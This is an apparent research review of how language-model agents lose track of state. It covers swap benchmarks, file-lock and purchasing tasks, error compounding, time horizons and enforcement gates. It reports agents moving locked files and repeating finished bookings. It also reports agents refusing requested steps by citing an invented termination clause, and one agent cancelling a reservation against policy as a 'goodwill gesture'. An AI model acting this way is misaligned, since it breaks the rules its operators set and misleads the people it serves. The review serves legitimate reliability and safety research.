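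When Qwen3-14B wrote out its steps, it was almost perfect even at 24 swaps. When it had to answer immediately, it got 58 percent of two-swap problems right and did no better than chance on problems with four or more. None of the other models could follow four swaps without writing them out. Combining four swaps in pairs takes only two rounds, and these models have dozens of layers, so depth is not the obstacle. Small models trained only on rearrangements learn to combine them in pairs, but general training evidently did not teach these larger models a version of that method that works here.

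To test whether the written steps determine the answer, Xin also replaced one state in the middle of a model's solution with a different arrangement and let the model continue. At least 97 percent of the time, Qwen3-14B continued from the false state to the answer that state implied. No model returned to the correct states in more than 6 percent of cases. In effect, the written state is the model's memory, and the model does not check it against the earlier swaps. This helps anyone who monitors the reasoning, but a single wrong line can make everything after it wrong.

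Written steps delay failure but don't prevent it. Lee gave longer sequences to Qwen3.8-27B, the model whose score on two rearrangements rose from 3 to 96 percent with written steps. It made no errors with 8, 16 or 32 rearrangements, using about 240 tokens per rearrangement. It got every state right in 23 of 25 sequences of 64 rearrangements, 6 of 8 sequences of 128, and 1 of 4 sequences of 256. It never reached its output limit, so the failures were tracking errors.

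In an agent, visible reasoning can prevent many forbidden actions. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning in Mouseli and Moayedi's file-lock task, 22.8 percent of its attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. When it reasoned first, the rate fell to between 1.4 and 2.3 percent. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 15.2 percent to between 3.4 and 4.8 percent. The content of the reasoning mattered, because neither a row of dots of the same length nor an accurate table of every file's lock status reproduced the benefit. Mouseli and Moayedi conclude that reasoning afresh at each step provides most of the benefit, because it makes the agent's action respond to later events.

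To test that response, the researchers chose 75 moments at which the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, then announced that a background job had toggled the lock. The file was now locked, so the agent was not allowed to move it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved it in 31 cases with its earlier notes in the prompt and in 10 with them removed, so this agent did better with no notes than with outdated ones. With the notes and fresh reasoning, it still moved the file in 21 cases.

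In all 21 cases, the same file had been toggled before, which suggested that the model was confusing the new announcement with an old one. So Mouseli and Moayedi labeled each announcement with its place in the sequence, such as "Event after command 4". In a rerun with these labels, forbidden moves fell from 26 to 13. The labels gave no information about the lock, so part of the difficulty was telling similar events apart.

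Keeping earlier reasoning in the prompt can still help in longer tasks. Over 16 turns, it reduced Qwen3-8B's violations from 4.6 to 1.7 percent, even though the agent also reasoned at every turn. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) reports a stronger effect. In its test, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, had to compute an MD5 hash, a fixed-length code derived from a text, over 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, while the model had to carry four large numbers from one call to the next.

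The model produced the correct code in 21 runs, a wrong code in 13, and no code in 71. It therefore succeeded in 62 percent of completed runs but only 20 percent of all runs, some of which were aborted development runs. Success collapsed when the serving software removed earlier reasoning from the prompt. Moving the same text into the model's visible replies did not help, so the reasoning had to stay in its expected format. Pai and Xian work for a company, LeanMCP, and call their run counts provisional, so the exact rates deserve little weight.

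### Reading and composing separately

In Lee's second method, an external program does the composition instead of the model. For the room-swap documents, the model receives 50 lines at a time and returns the pair of people on each line. The program, which Lee calls a register, then applies the swaps in order. It stores the current arrangement as one of 120 numbers and looks up each new arrangement in a table, so it makes no errors of its own.

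Seven models tried the longest documents both with and without the register. With it, all seven solved all five documents, including the four models that had solved none without it. Since the swaps were the same both times, those failures must have come from composing the swaps, not reading them. The method was also faster and cheaper. Sonnet's median time per document fell from 136 to 10 seconds when it read the chunks in parallel, and its average cost fell by 55 percent. On the StateBench problems in the table above, every model using the register got 29 or 30 of 30 right at every level.

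A simpler program did just as well on the room swaps, solving all 15 documents in a fraction of a millisecond each. Every line has the same format, so the program could extract the names with a short text-matching rule. A language model is worth using only where the events are too irregular for such a rule.

Lee also built a version that needs no written output. A small component, trained on the internal activity of a frozen model with 0.8 billion parameters, identifies each event as the model reads the text. It read every event correctly in 299 sequences of 43,687 rearrangements each. When Lee repeated the test on another machine with 299 new sequences, one failed because the component misread event 278. That error left the state wrong at all 43,410 positions from there to the end.

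The component misread only one of some 13 million events, but later events in this task could not correct the mistake. An overwrite would have erased it, but every rearrangement here is reversible, so two different arrangements stay different when they undergo the same changes. The component's margin for the wrong answer was also wider than its margin for some correct ones, so a confidence threshold strict enough to catch this error would also have flagged correct readings.

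The register can instead keep several possible states until a later observation rules some of them out. Lee tested this on recorded outputs that contained 24 misreads. The true state always stayed among the candidates, and the register never marked a wrong state as certain. But without such an observation, the register could not give a definite state at 74 to 99.7 percent of positions in long sequences. An agent that relied on it would often have to check its surroundings again before doing anything irreversible.

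The method did poorly on messy text. Lee took 500 comments from software projects' issue trackers, where a phrase such as "moving this to the next release" may indicate a change without naming the new value. A specially trained four-billion-parameter model identified the recorded value in 68.8 percent of cases, compared with 61.0 percent for a baseline based on how often each value occurred. When limited to answers it was very confident in, it made no errors but covered just 22 comments. On questions about long chat histories, adding the register lowered GPT-6.1 Terra's accuracy from 94.7 to 86.0 percent. Even an exact register depends on reading the events correctly, and many agent transcripts mix regular command output with loosely worded messages.

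Lee has a commercial interest in the method. The paper comes from a company, Attractor Dynamics, which is withholding the trained components and training procedure and grants no patent license. Outsiders can rescore the recorded answers but cannot rebuild the version of the method that reads a model's internal activity. Lee does report the method's failures in detail, and the finding that several models can read swaps but cannot compose them does not depend on the withheld parts.

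### Models trained to simulate code

Another approach is to train a model on written states. The best-known example is Meta's Code World Model (CWM). *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) describes it as the first openly available large language model trained at scale on records of Python programs as they ran. To predict what a program does, CWM writes out each line as the program would execute it and the values of the variables, a step-by-step record that ordinary text leaves out.

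*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) found that CWM predicted the output of short programs well, with 85.0 percent accuracy on CruxEval and 91.4 percent on HumanEval, another standard test. Some of its failures were on programs with so many steps that the record exceeded the 8,000-token limit. Most of the others involved strings (pieces of text). On CruxEval, strings made up 46 percent of the correct outputs but 73 percent of the wrong answers.

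Rahmani tested CWM on chains of simple functions applied to strings and other kinds of data. CWM correctly applied five functions in a row to numbers, lists and other non-string data every time, though there were only ten problems of each kind. With strings, its accuracy fell from 75 percent for two functions to 25 percent for five. Rahmani attributes this to the fact that the same characters can form different tokens depending on their neighbors, so a small edit may change the tokens that represent the whole string. If this is right, it matters for agents because file paths, server names and commands are strings.

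To test longer runs, Rahmani used programs that repeatedly rearrange the values of five variables, as in the S5 task. CWM's accuracy fell as the programs grew from 8 to 128 commands and collapsed beyond 64. GPT-5's accuracy also fell as the programs got longer, but it was instructed to give only the final values, so it is unclear how much intermediate work it did.

CWM's errors usually began when it wrote down the wrong next command, even though the whole program was in its prompt. It then applied that command and carried the wrong values forward. When Rahmani supplied the correct command at each step and left CWM to work out the new values, CWM got the final answer right on 90 percent of 128-command programs.

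In the room-swap test, by contrast, models could read the events but several could not compose them. CWM writes the full state after every command, so it composes only one step at a time, but it must find its place again in a long list of similar lines. Small transformers that wrote out every running total probably failed on longer lists for the same reason. An agent reconstructing a server's state from an old log faces both difficulties, because it has to find each relevant command among many that look alike and then apply them all in the right order.

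## What the shortcut evidence predicts for agents

The laboratory results show that models can lose track of a state. To predict from them that an agent will delete a live database, one needs five premises:

1. The agent works under a rule that depends on the state, and the state can change during the task.
2. When it acts, the agent relies on what it has worked out from the transcript and does not look again.
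3. It has worked out the wrong state. The evidence for this is good for models that answer at once. For models that reason in writing it depends on the model, since some can now track 1,000 swaps.
4. The wrong state determines the action. In Mouseli and Moayedi's file-lock task, most of Qwen3-8B's violations without reasoning had another cause.
5. Nothing else prevents the harm, such as an access restriction, a confirmation step or a backup.

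An accident of this kind requires all five conditions, so it can't be more likely than the least likely of them. The laboratory evidence is mostly relevant to the third condition.

### Breaking a rule by mistake

Let S_a be the set of states in which a state-dependent safety rule allows an action a. The agent has no direct access to the true state q_t, so it applies the rule to its own estimate. It breaks the rule when the estimate is in S_a but the true state is not.

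Suppose an agent may pay customers up to $500 a day in refunds without asking anyone. It has paid $470 but has recorded the total as $420, so it pays another $60 and ends the day at $530. The agent applied the rule correctly to a wrong number. Training it to be more obedient would not have prevented the overpayment, and someone reading its reasoning for bad intent would have seen it carefully check the limit.

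Many errors about the state do not lead an agent to break a rule. If the agent had paid $420 and believed it had paid $470, it would have asked for approval it did not need. If it had paid $150 and believed it had paid $100, the error would have made no difference to this refund. A model's error rate on a tracking test is therefore likely to be higher than the rate at which it would break a rule for this reason.

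### Which facts should fail first

The four levels of update give a rough way to rank the facts that safety rules depend on.

| Level | Fact | Rule that depends on it | Where the agent could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once | Scope of the task | Change only files in the project folder | The original instructions |
| Overwrite | Permission granted or revoked | Send emails only while permission stands | The latest message about it |
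| Self-referential | Money spent so far | Ask before the total passes $500 | The account's ledger |
| By reference | Which of several renamed folders or swapped servers is live | Restart only test servers | The folders or servers themselves |

If agents rely on unaided tracking, they should lose track of the facts at the bottom in shorter transcripts than the facts at the top. Theory and results from small trained models support this prediction, as do the StateBench results of the four frontier models that did well on the upper two levels and collapsed on the lower two.

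Errors also last longer at the lower levels. An agent might misread one update in 1,000, in a transcript with 200 updates. If each update grants or revokes a permission, the agent is wrong about the permission 0.1 percent of the time, because the last update overwrites any earlier error. If each update swaps two of five servers, one misread leaves the arrangement wrong after every later swap, unless a second misread cancels it. The chance of at least one misread is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18 percent. The chance of restarting the live server by mistake is lower, because some wrong arrangements only mix up the test servers.

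*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* found a similar pattern in its own test problems. Average sensitivity was low for write-once and overwrite problems and much higher for the other two levels.

The ranking has exceptions. Two servers that only trade places with each other belong on the third level, like the folders `blue` and `green`. A spending total that can only rise, and that matters only until it reaches a limit, formally belongs to the write-once level because it can never return to an earlier value, even though the code updates it with `spent = spent + 60`. This no longer holds if the account can receive refunds. The agent also needs an exact total only near the limit, whereas a single missed swap can matter at any time.

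The most fragile kind of fact also doesn't necessarily cause the most accidents. At the error rates above, agents would make about one mistake in 1,000 decisions that depend on a permission, and about one in every five or six that depend on the arrangement of swapped servers. If agents deal with permissions hundreds of times as often, the two kinds of fact would cause about the same number of mistakes.

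These predictions come from laboratory results, not from studies of agents. They assume that an agent tracks its surroundings the same way a model tracks variables in a test.

### How far a small error rate goes

Suppose that every step succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. It then completes n steps without error with probability p^n. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve for the horizon length H, the number of steps that the agent can complete at a success rate s:

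H = ln s / ln p

| Step accuracy | Horizon at 50% success | At 99% success | At 99.9% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 1 step | Less than 1 step |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 | 10 |
| 99.999% | 69,314 | 1,005 | 100 |

An agent with 99.9 percent step accuracy has a 50 percent chance of completing 693 steps, but a 99 percent chance of completing only about 10. Under this formula, the horizon at 50 percent reliability is about 69 times as long as the horizon at 99 percent, whatever the step accuracy.

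Sinha and colleagues draw a hopeful conclusion from the same formula. When step accuracy is already close to 100 percent, tiny gains greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. Raising step accuracy from about 99.86 to 99.93 percent doubles the length of task that a model completes half the time, from 512 steps to 1,024. This improvement would barely show on a benchmark of short tasks.

The formula assumes that step accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent, and that the agent never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues made these assumptions only for illustration, then tested whether step accuracy stays constant.

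### Errors that lead to more errors

The model's task was to keep a running sum. It received a dictionary that matched many five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to the total. The model didn't need outside knowledge or a plan, so its failures had to come from mistakes in carrying out the steps.

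The researchers tested versions of Qwen3 and Gemma3 with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without intermediate steps. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of having made no errors. With a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, that chance would not have dropped below 50 percent until turn 69.

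The models made new errors at a rising rate as the conversation went on. The researchers scored each turn on whether the model had correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so a turn was not marked wrong just because it carried forward an old error.

Sinha and colleagues considered whether the growing length of the conversation made every turn harder or the models were imitating their own mistakes. To separate these causes, they replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, the smaller models still did worse than on their first turn, so length had some effect, but the largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect. All the models did worse as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*, and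 larger models were just as prone to it.

Self-conditioning makes agents less reliable than the formula suggests, because a first mistake raises the chance of a second. It differs from a persistent wrong state because an overwrite can correct the state but leaves the mistaken answer in the transcript, where the model can imitate it.

Thinking removed the effect in their tests. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering had stable accuracy at turn 100, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement training may have taught the models to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern, or the chat format may have helped by deleting earlier reasoning. The models' reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers. Deleting the history also helped models that did not think, but asking them to check their own answers only partly helped.

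Old conclusions in an agent's prompt can mislead it, as outdated notes did in the file-lock task, but the agent may also need them, as gpt-oss-120b did to compute its hash. Agents cannot just discard their history, because it may hold the only record of a swap. Sinha and colleagues report self-conditioning in more realistic settings, including GAIA, a test of general assistants, and WebShop, a simulated online store.

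In 2025, the researchers measured the longest list of words that a model could add up in one turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. The scores, now out of date, were 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the error rate per step were constant, GPT-5's result would imply a step accuracy of about 99.99 percent, and the model could add up only about 98 words with 99 percent success. Addition is also easier than tracking swaps, because the order of the numbers does not matter.

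### Rising error rates

Guo, Wu and Yiu's study of twelve models includes a formula for errors that become more likely with depth. In their slides, Guo and colleagues write the chance of an error at step d as

ε(d) = ε₀ + γd / L

where ε₀ is the starting error rate, γ sets how fast it rises, and L is an effective length of the context. The chance of reaching step m without an error is then at most

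exp(−mε₀ − γm(m + 1) / 2L)

The squared term makes success fall faster and faster, and their data fit this pattern. Accuracy was 78 percent at 10 steps, so a constant error rate would give 47 percent at 30 steps and 29 percent at 50. Actual accuracy was 34 percent and less than 10 percent. But each step may also be harder in deeper puzzles, because the model has to search for its moves, so the curve alone does not show that tracking was getting worse.

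If an agent's error rate starts at 0.1 percent per step and rises linearly, doubling by step 100, its 50 percent horizon is about 285 steps, compared with 693 if the rate stayed constant. Its 99 percent horizon is still nearly 10 steps, because the error rate has hardly risen by then. When a task demands high reliability, the error rate in the first few steps matters more than whether it rises later.

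Guo and colleagues go further and argue that attention imposes a fixed ceiling of roughly 20 to 30 exact steps, which training cannot remove. Fine-tuning their models raised accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and asking for longer reasoning by 0.8. They say they would change their conclusion if a model did as well beyond the ceiling without tools as their models did with them. Claude Sonnet 5.5's perfect score on Lee's 1,000-swap documents comes close to meeting that condition, though following a list of swaps is easier than finding one. The formula may still describe how errors grow, but there is little reason to expect current models to be limited to 20 or 30 exact steps.

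### Half-lives and time horizons

Data on real software tasks seem to point the other way. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives agents tasks that take a skilled person different amounts of time. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. An agent may finish a two-hour task in much less than two hours, because task length measures difficulty by how long the task takes a person.

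Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's data fit a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human. If so, the 50 percent horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, is like the half-life of a radioactive atom. Forethought's version of the paper suggests that this could be because a task may consist of many steps, any of which can end the attempt.

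Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of surviving to time t is exp(−(λt)^k). The risk of failure per minute (the hazard) is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is less than 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, usually between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. For humans, k was about 0.37. In February 2026, Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and gave up the assumption of a constant hazard.

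For a given 50 percent horizon, a falling hazard shortens the horizon at high reliability, because more failures come early enough to affect even short tasks. METR (2026) estimated in March that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours. Its 99 percent horizon would be about 10 minutes with a constant hazard, but 37 seconds with k = 0.6.

Hamilton's Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve fit the data about equally well, so the data cannot show which is right. But Ord notes that the Weibull curve's 99 percent horizon is one twentieth of the logistic curve's. METR does not report 99 percent horizons, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short. The agents it tests occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. When METR refitted the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's 80 percent horizon nearly doubled, to more than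 two hours.

A falling hazard on METR's tasks can coexist with rising error rates within a run. METR scores each attempt as a pass or a failure and compares tasks of different lengths, so its curve does not show when in a run the agent went wrong. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can also produce a falling hazard, even if no single attempt becomes safer as it continues. Suppose an agent never fails on half its tasks and has a 10 percent chance of failing at each step on the other half. Averaged over the attempts still going, the risk is 5 percent at the first step but only about 1 percent after 20 steps, because most of the hard attempts have already failed.

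METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports such a mixture. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so its errors were far from independent. A hundred clean runs of one job are therefore weak evidence that an agent will be safe on a slightly different one. One would expect the same if models rely on shortcuts that work only on familiar inputs.

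The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly changed across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, then rose steadily for longer ones. If the risk of failure per human minute were constant, difficulty would rise across the shorter tasks too.

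METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length, called the time horizon, has been doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, found that different assumptions changed the doubling times by less than 10 percent, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

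Horizons are much shorter on the work that AI companies give their own agents. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with extrapolations of METR's trend. At 80 percent success, the extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Faisal gives the actual horizons as 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Naam attributes the gap to messier work. Lost state could contribute, but so could vague instructions or missing background, and the horizons alone don't show which is responsible.

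### The case that agents can look again

METR's long horizons also support the rival prediction that limits on unaided tracking may matter little, because agents look at their surroundings, use tools and correct their mistakes. A week of human work could easily take an agent 1,000 steps. If the agent never corrected a mistake, it would have to get each step right 99.93 percent of the time to have an even chance of success. Agents may be that accurate, but it seems more likely that they make mistakes, notice a failed test or an error message, and try again.

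Inspecting something again has the same effect as an overwrite, because it replaces the agent's belief along with any errors in it. The agent that misreads one swap in 1,000 has a 63 percent chance of misreading at least one over 1,000 swaps. If it inspects the servers after every tenth swap, the chance that it has misread one since the last inspection never exceeds 1 percent, however long it runs. Repeated inspection therefore moves a fact from the bottom of the table to the second row.

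Tools can have a similar benefit. Guo and colleagues let four models hand the computation to a program, and accuracy rose from 28–42 percent to 90–94 percent. They take this as evidence of a limit in the models, but it equally supports the view that the limit need not matter in an agent with a code tool. Lee's register also supports that view.

This reply has three main weaknesses. One is that the agent has to decide to check. If it checks only when it is unsure, it will miss errors it is confident about, like the misread event in Lee's test. Always checking before an irreversible action avoids this problem.

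The second weakness is that some facts are recorded only in the transcript. An agent can list a folder or query a ledger, but a permission that a user gave in conversation may have no other record, so the agent has to find the latest message about it or ask the user. Finding that message is an overwrite problem, which models do fairly well on. The facts that are hardest to track are therefore often the easiest to check, which supports the rival prediction.

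Self-correction is also least useful where safety matters most. An agent can rerun a failed test, but it can't recover a deleted database that has no backup. Sinha and colleagues recommend self-correction for tasks in which mistakes are acceptable and easy to undo. METR mostly scores its tasks on the final result, so an agent can make many errors and still pass if it corrects them, but it can't undo a violation of a rule against deleting live data.

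### What would tell the two apart

The two accounts make different predictions about experiments in which researchers know the true state and can vary one feature at a time.

| Observation | If unaided tracking is the main limit | If re-observation makes up for it |
|---|---|---|
| Violations at each level of update, in transcripts of equal length | More at the lower levels | About equal wherever the agent can check |
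| More updates since the agent last looked | More violations | Little change, because the agent looks before it acts |
| Researchers block the commands for inspecting the state | Little change | Many more violations |
| Researchers state the true facts just before the action | Far fewer violations | Little change, because the agent already knew |
| What the agent believes when it breaks a rule | Something false about the state | Rarely something false that it could have checked |

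The third row is especially useful because an agent that rarely looks loses little when it can no longer look. The fourth row is harder to interpret. If violations continue after researchers state the true facts, the agent may have already known those facts, or it may be failing to use what it knows. Only the last row separates these explanations, and a direct question may not be enough to fill it in, since Qwen3-8B could say that a file was locked and still move it.

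## Experiments that give agents the true state

If agents fail because they lose track of their surroundings, telling them the correct state should fix those failures. Researchers can test this by running the same tasks with and without a message that gives the current state. An improvement would not prove that the agent had lost track, because the message may only draw its attention to information it already had.

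### Perfect help in three game worlds

In *LUMINA*, Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026) ran this test in simple games, where a program can compute the true state and the best moves. They call each source of perfect help an oracle. The state oracle reports the current state before every action, and the plan oracle suggests a next step on an optimal route to the goal. The history oracle deletes the earlier transcript, so it works only with the state oracle, whose report replaces the deleted text.

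- In ListWorld, the agent shortens a list by removing one element at a time, from left to right. To turn 7, 3, 9, 4 into 3, 4, it first removes the 7 at position 0. The 9 then moves from position 2 to position 1, so an agent that still removes position 2 deletes the 4 and cannot get it back.
- In TreeWorld, the agent searches a tree for a node with a given value. It can ask for the children of only one node at a time, so it has to remember which nodes it has not yet opened.
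- In GridWorld, the agent walks to a goal on a square grid while avoiding holes.

The agents were mainly Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote some reasoning before each action, but the researchers turned off the models' built-in thinking mode because token limits had lowered scores in that mode during early runs. The results may therefore not hold for agents that think at length.

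Each oracle raised success in most settings, but the size of the gain varied widely. The state oracle was the most useful in TreeWorld but made little difference in GridWorld. In ListWorld, deleting the history produced the largest gain, which suggests that old text can hurt an agent's performance even when the agent is given the correct state.

This pattern does not follow the four levels of update. An opened node stays opened, so TreeWorld's state belongs to the easy write-once level. The coordinates of a grid position go up and down as the agent moves, which puts them on the harder self-referential level. But the position is only two numbers, which the agent can restate at every turn, while the unopened nodes may be many and scattered across the transcript. In short tasks, the amount an agent has to remember may matter more than the kind of update.

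To compare models of different sizes, Rakhsha and colleagues gave larger models longer tasks, so that all started from similar success rates. The larger models then gained more from the state oracle. Deleting the history helped the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters but hurt those with 14 and 32 billion. GPT-4o also began to do worse without its history in ListWorld. This may be because larger models benefit more from their own earlier reasoning.

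Even when agents almost never finished a task, more than 60 percent of their steps were optimal. Most failures came from an occasional wrong step, which is enough to lose the game in ListWorld. The state oracle removes one cause of wrong steps, but the agent still has to choose an action that fits the state.

### Four ways to pass on the state

In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) varied how strongly the task state influenced the agent. In their main test, a user gives the agent a purchasing project with 5 to 18 steps, such as choosing a vendor and placing an order. Over 44 turns, the user asks for steps out of order, cancels one, and changes what some others depend on.

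The researchers describe the project as a task-state machine,

G = (V, E, σ, α)

where V is the set of steps and E lists which steps must come before which. The status σ of a step is cancelled if the user has cancelled it, done if there is valid evidence that the agent carried it out, blocked if a required earlier step is unfinished, and otherwise to do. The set α contains any finished step that the user has explicitly ordered again. The agent can go wrong in six ways.

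| Error | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Re-execution | Repeats a finished step without an order to redo it |
| Superseded | Carries out a cancelled step |
| Premature | Carries out a blocked step |
| Omission | Does not carry out a requested step that is ready |
| Unrequested | Carries out a step other than the one requested |
| Refused redo | Refuses to repeat a step that the user has ordered again |

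To carry out a step, the agent writes a line containing the step's code and the work-order number from the user's latest message. A program checks these lines by exact match, so no model has to judge the answers. An episode is a *strict success* only if the agent makes none of the six errors.

This state is easy to track according to the four levels of update. Finished and cancelled steps stay that way, and the list of required steps changes only once. If update difficulty were the main problem, the agents should do well.

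The experiment compared four conditions. In the first, the agent had only the plan and the transcript. In the *checklist* condition, every user message also included an exact list of each step's status. In the *directive* condition, the agent received a one-line instruction about the requested step, for example that it was already done and the agent should not redo it. The *enforcement* condition added a gate that rejected any booking inconsistent with the recorded state.

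One episode shows how the conditions differ. At turn 15, the agent obtained an insurance certificate and booked it under work order W1941. At turn 20, the user asked it to sort out the delivery insurance and gave a new number, W7375, but did not ask it to redo anything. The agent should have answered that the certificate was already there. With only the transcript, it booked the step again. With the checklist, it noted that the step was already done, then booked it again. With the directive, it pointed to the original work order and booked nothing. It also cited the original work order in the enforcement condition, so the gate had nothing to reject.

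The table gives strict success over 128 episodes with ten-step plans. The two models are Qwen3-235B, with 235 billion parameters, and the smaller Qwen3.6-35B.

| What the agent gets | 235B, no reasoning | Same runs, lenient scoring | 235B, reasoning each turn | 35B, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 38% | 50% | 80% | 25% |
| Exact checklist | 55% | 79% | 80% | 32% |
| Directives | 84% | 90% | 88% | 68% |
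| Enforcement | 98% | 98% | 95% | 98% |

Giving the larger model the exact state raised its success rate by 17 percentage points, but the model still failed in 45 percent of episodes. Telling it what the state implied helped much more.

Agents sometimes cited a booking code while refusing to do the work. The main scoring counts this as a booking, but the lenient scoring does not. Under the lenient scoring, the checklist does almost as well as the directives, and with ten-step plans the remaining difference could be due to chance.

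The 98 percent success rate with enforcement is also due more to the gate than to the agent. A simple program with no memory, which tried to book every request, succeeded in 99 to 100 percent of episodes behind the same gate.

### Knowing the state and acting against it

The agent that read "done" and booked the step anyway had the information it needed. To see how common this was, Zhang and colleagues collected the moments when a user mentioned a finished step under a new work-order number, 248 for the larger model and 227 for the smaller one. At each moment, they kept the preceding conversation fixed, changed one thing, and sampled new replies. They did the same at 100 moments per model in a version where the agent acts by calling tools instead of writing booking lines. The table shows how often the agent repeated the step.

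| Change | 235B, text | 235B, tools | 35B, text | 35B, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 9% | 47% | 2% |
| Checklist in the user's message | 10% | 2% | 48% | 1% |
| Checklist in the system prompt | 21% | 9% | 48% | 2% |
| "Already done" directive in the user's message | 1% | 0% | 34% | 0% |
| Agent's own record of the step erased | 79% | 13% | 91% | 3% |

When the agent's own booking was erased from the transcript, it had no way to know it had already made one, and in the text version the larger model repeated the step 79 percent of the time. When the booking was left in, the model usually avoided the mistake, so it was making at least some use of the transcript. The checklist halved the remaining errors when it appeared in the user's message but had no effect when the same words appeared in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. Since the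 information was the same in both places, the checklist must have worked mainly as a timely reminder.

Most of the larger model's remaining errors seem to come from not checking whether a step was already done. In 42 of 52 repeated bookings, its reply never mentioned that the step was done. The model confirmed that the required earlier steps were complete and booked again, treating the request as a new order.

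The smaller model contradicted itself more often. In 58 of its 103 repeated bookings, it wrote that the step was done and that it would not book a new order, then wrote the booking line. These contradictions nearly disappeared when the agent had to call a tool, so many of the lines may have been badly formatted citations rather than decisions to act. An experiment that counts written commands as actions can therefore overstate how often an agent acts against its own statements.

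An agent can break a state-dependent rule because it has the wrong state, because it has the right state in its prompt but does not consult it, or because it states the right facts and acts against them. Only the first is a failure of state tracking, and most of Qwen3-8B's violations in the file-lock task were not tracking failures.

Better tracking helps an agent that has the wrong state. An agent that does not consult the state needs a prompt at the right moment, and an agent that acts against the state needs something outside the model to block the action.

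Keeping its own record also helped the larger model. Its strict success rate was 70 percent when it had to write a status list after each change, compared with 55 percent when the researchers gave it a perfect list. The lead shrank to two points under lenient scoring, so it may come partly from cleaner refusals. The agent still repeated work while keeping its own list. In 24 of 26 repeated bookings that followed a mention of a finished step, the list already showed that step as done.

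### What reasoning at each turn repairs

In the ten-step episodes, reasoning before each reply raised the larger model's score from 38 to 80 percent with only the transcript, and adding the checklist brought no further improvement. This suggests that the model could find the state in the transcript when it reasoned first. With 15 steps and more dependencies between them, the reasoning model scored 63 percent with the transcript alone and 88 percent with the checklist, so supplying the state can still help a reasoning agent when there is more to track.

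Reasoning helped more when the instructions said that each step is performed once. An earlier version omitted this rule, and the reasoning model, given only the transcript, succeeded in just 29 percent of ten-step episodes, although these episodes also differed in the timing of the requests. In a more controlled comparison, the researchers ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on the same 32 episodes with and without the rule. Adding the rule raised its score from 16 to 32 when it reasoned, but only from 4 to 11 when it did not. Some apparent failures to track state are therefore reasonable readings of a vague instruction.

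Reasoning also introduced errors, and it could lead the agent to a false state even when the agent had a correct instruction. Across the enforcement runs with the larger model, the agent declined 17 steps that it had just been told to perform, and 12 of those refusals came from the reasoning version. In nine of them, the agent cited a made-up clause saying that the project had been terminated.

### Airline changes and a week of reminders

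Zhang and colleagues also tested the gate outside their own setup, on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy. The model first turned the policy into 16 rules that a program could check against the booking database. The table covers 100 runs per condition with Qwen3-235B, without reasoning. A wrong change is any database change that is not in the task's reference solution.

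| Policy check | Runs passed | Runs with a wrong change | Changes that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 54% | 26 |
| Show the relevant facts and rules | 52% | 38% | 4 |
| Warn once, then allow | 49% | 44% | 8 |
| Block | 54% | 35% | 0 |

The three kinds of check had similar pass rates, and the differences could be chance. The last column matters more for safety. Showing the facts prevented most rule-breaking changes, but four remained, and the agent made one of those after reading that the change was not permitted. With warnings, eight remained. In one of those eight, a customer said that a colleague had promised a cancellation, and the agent acknowledged that the reservation did not qualify but cancelled it "as a goodwill gesture".

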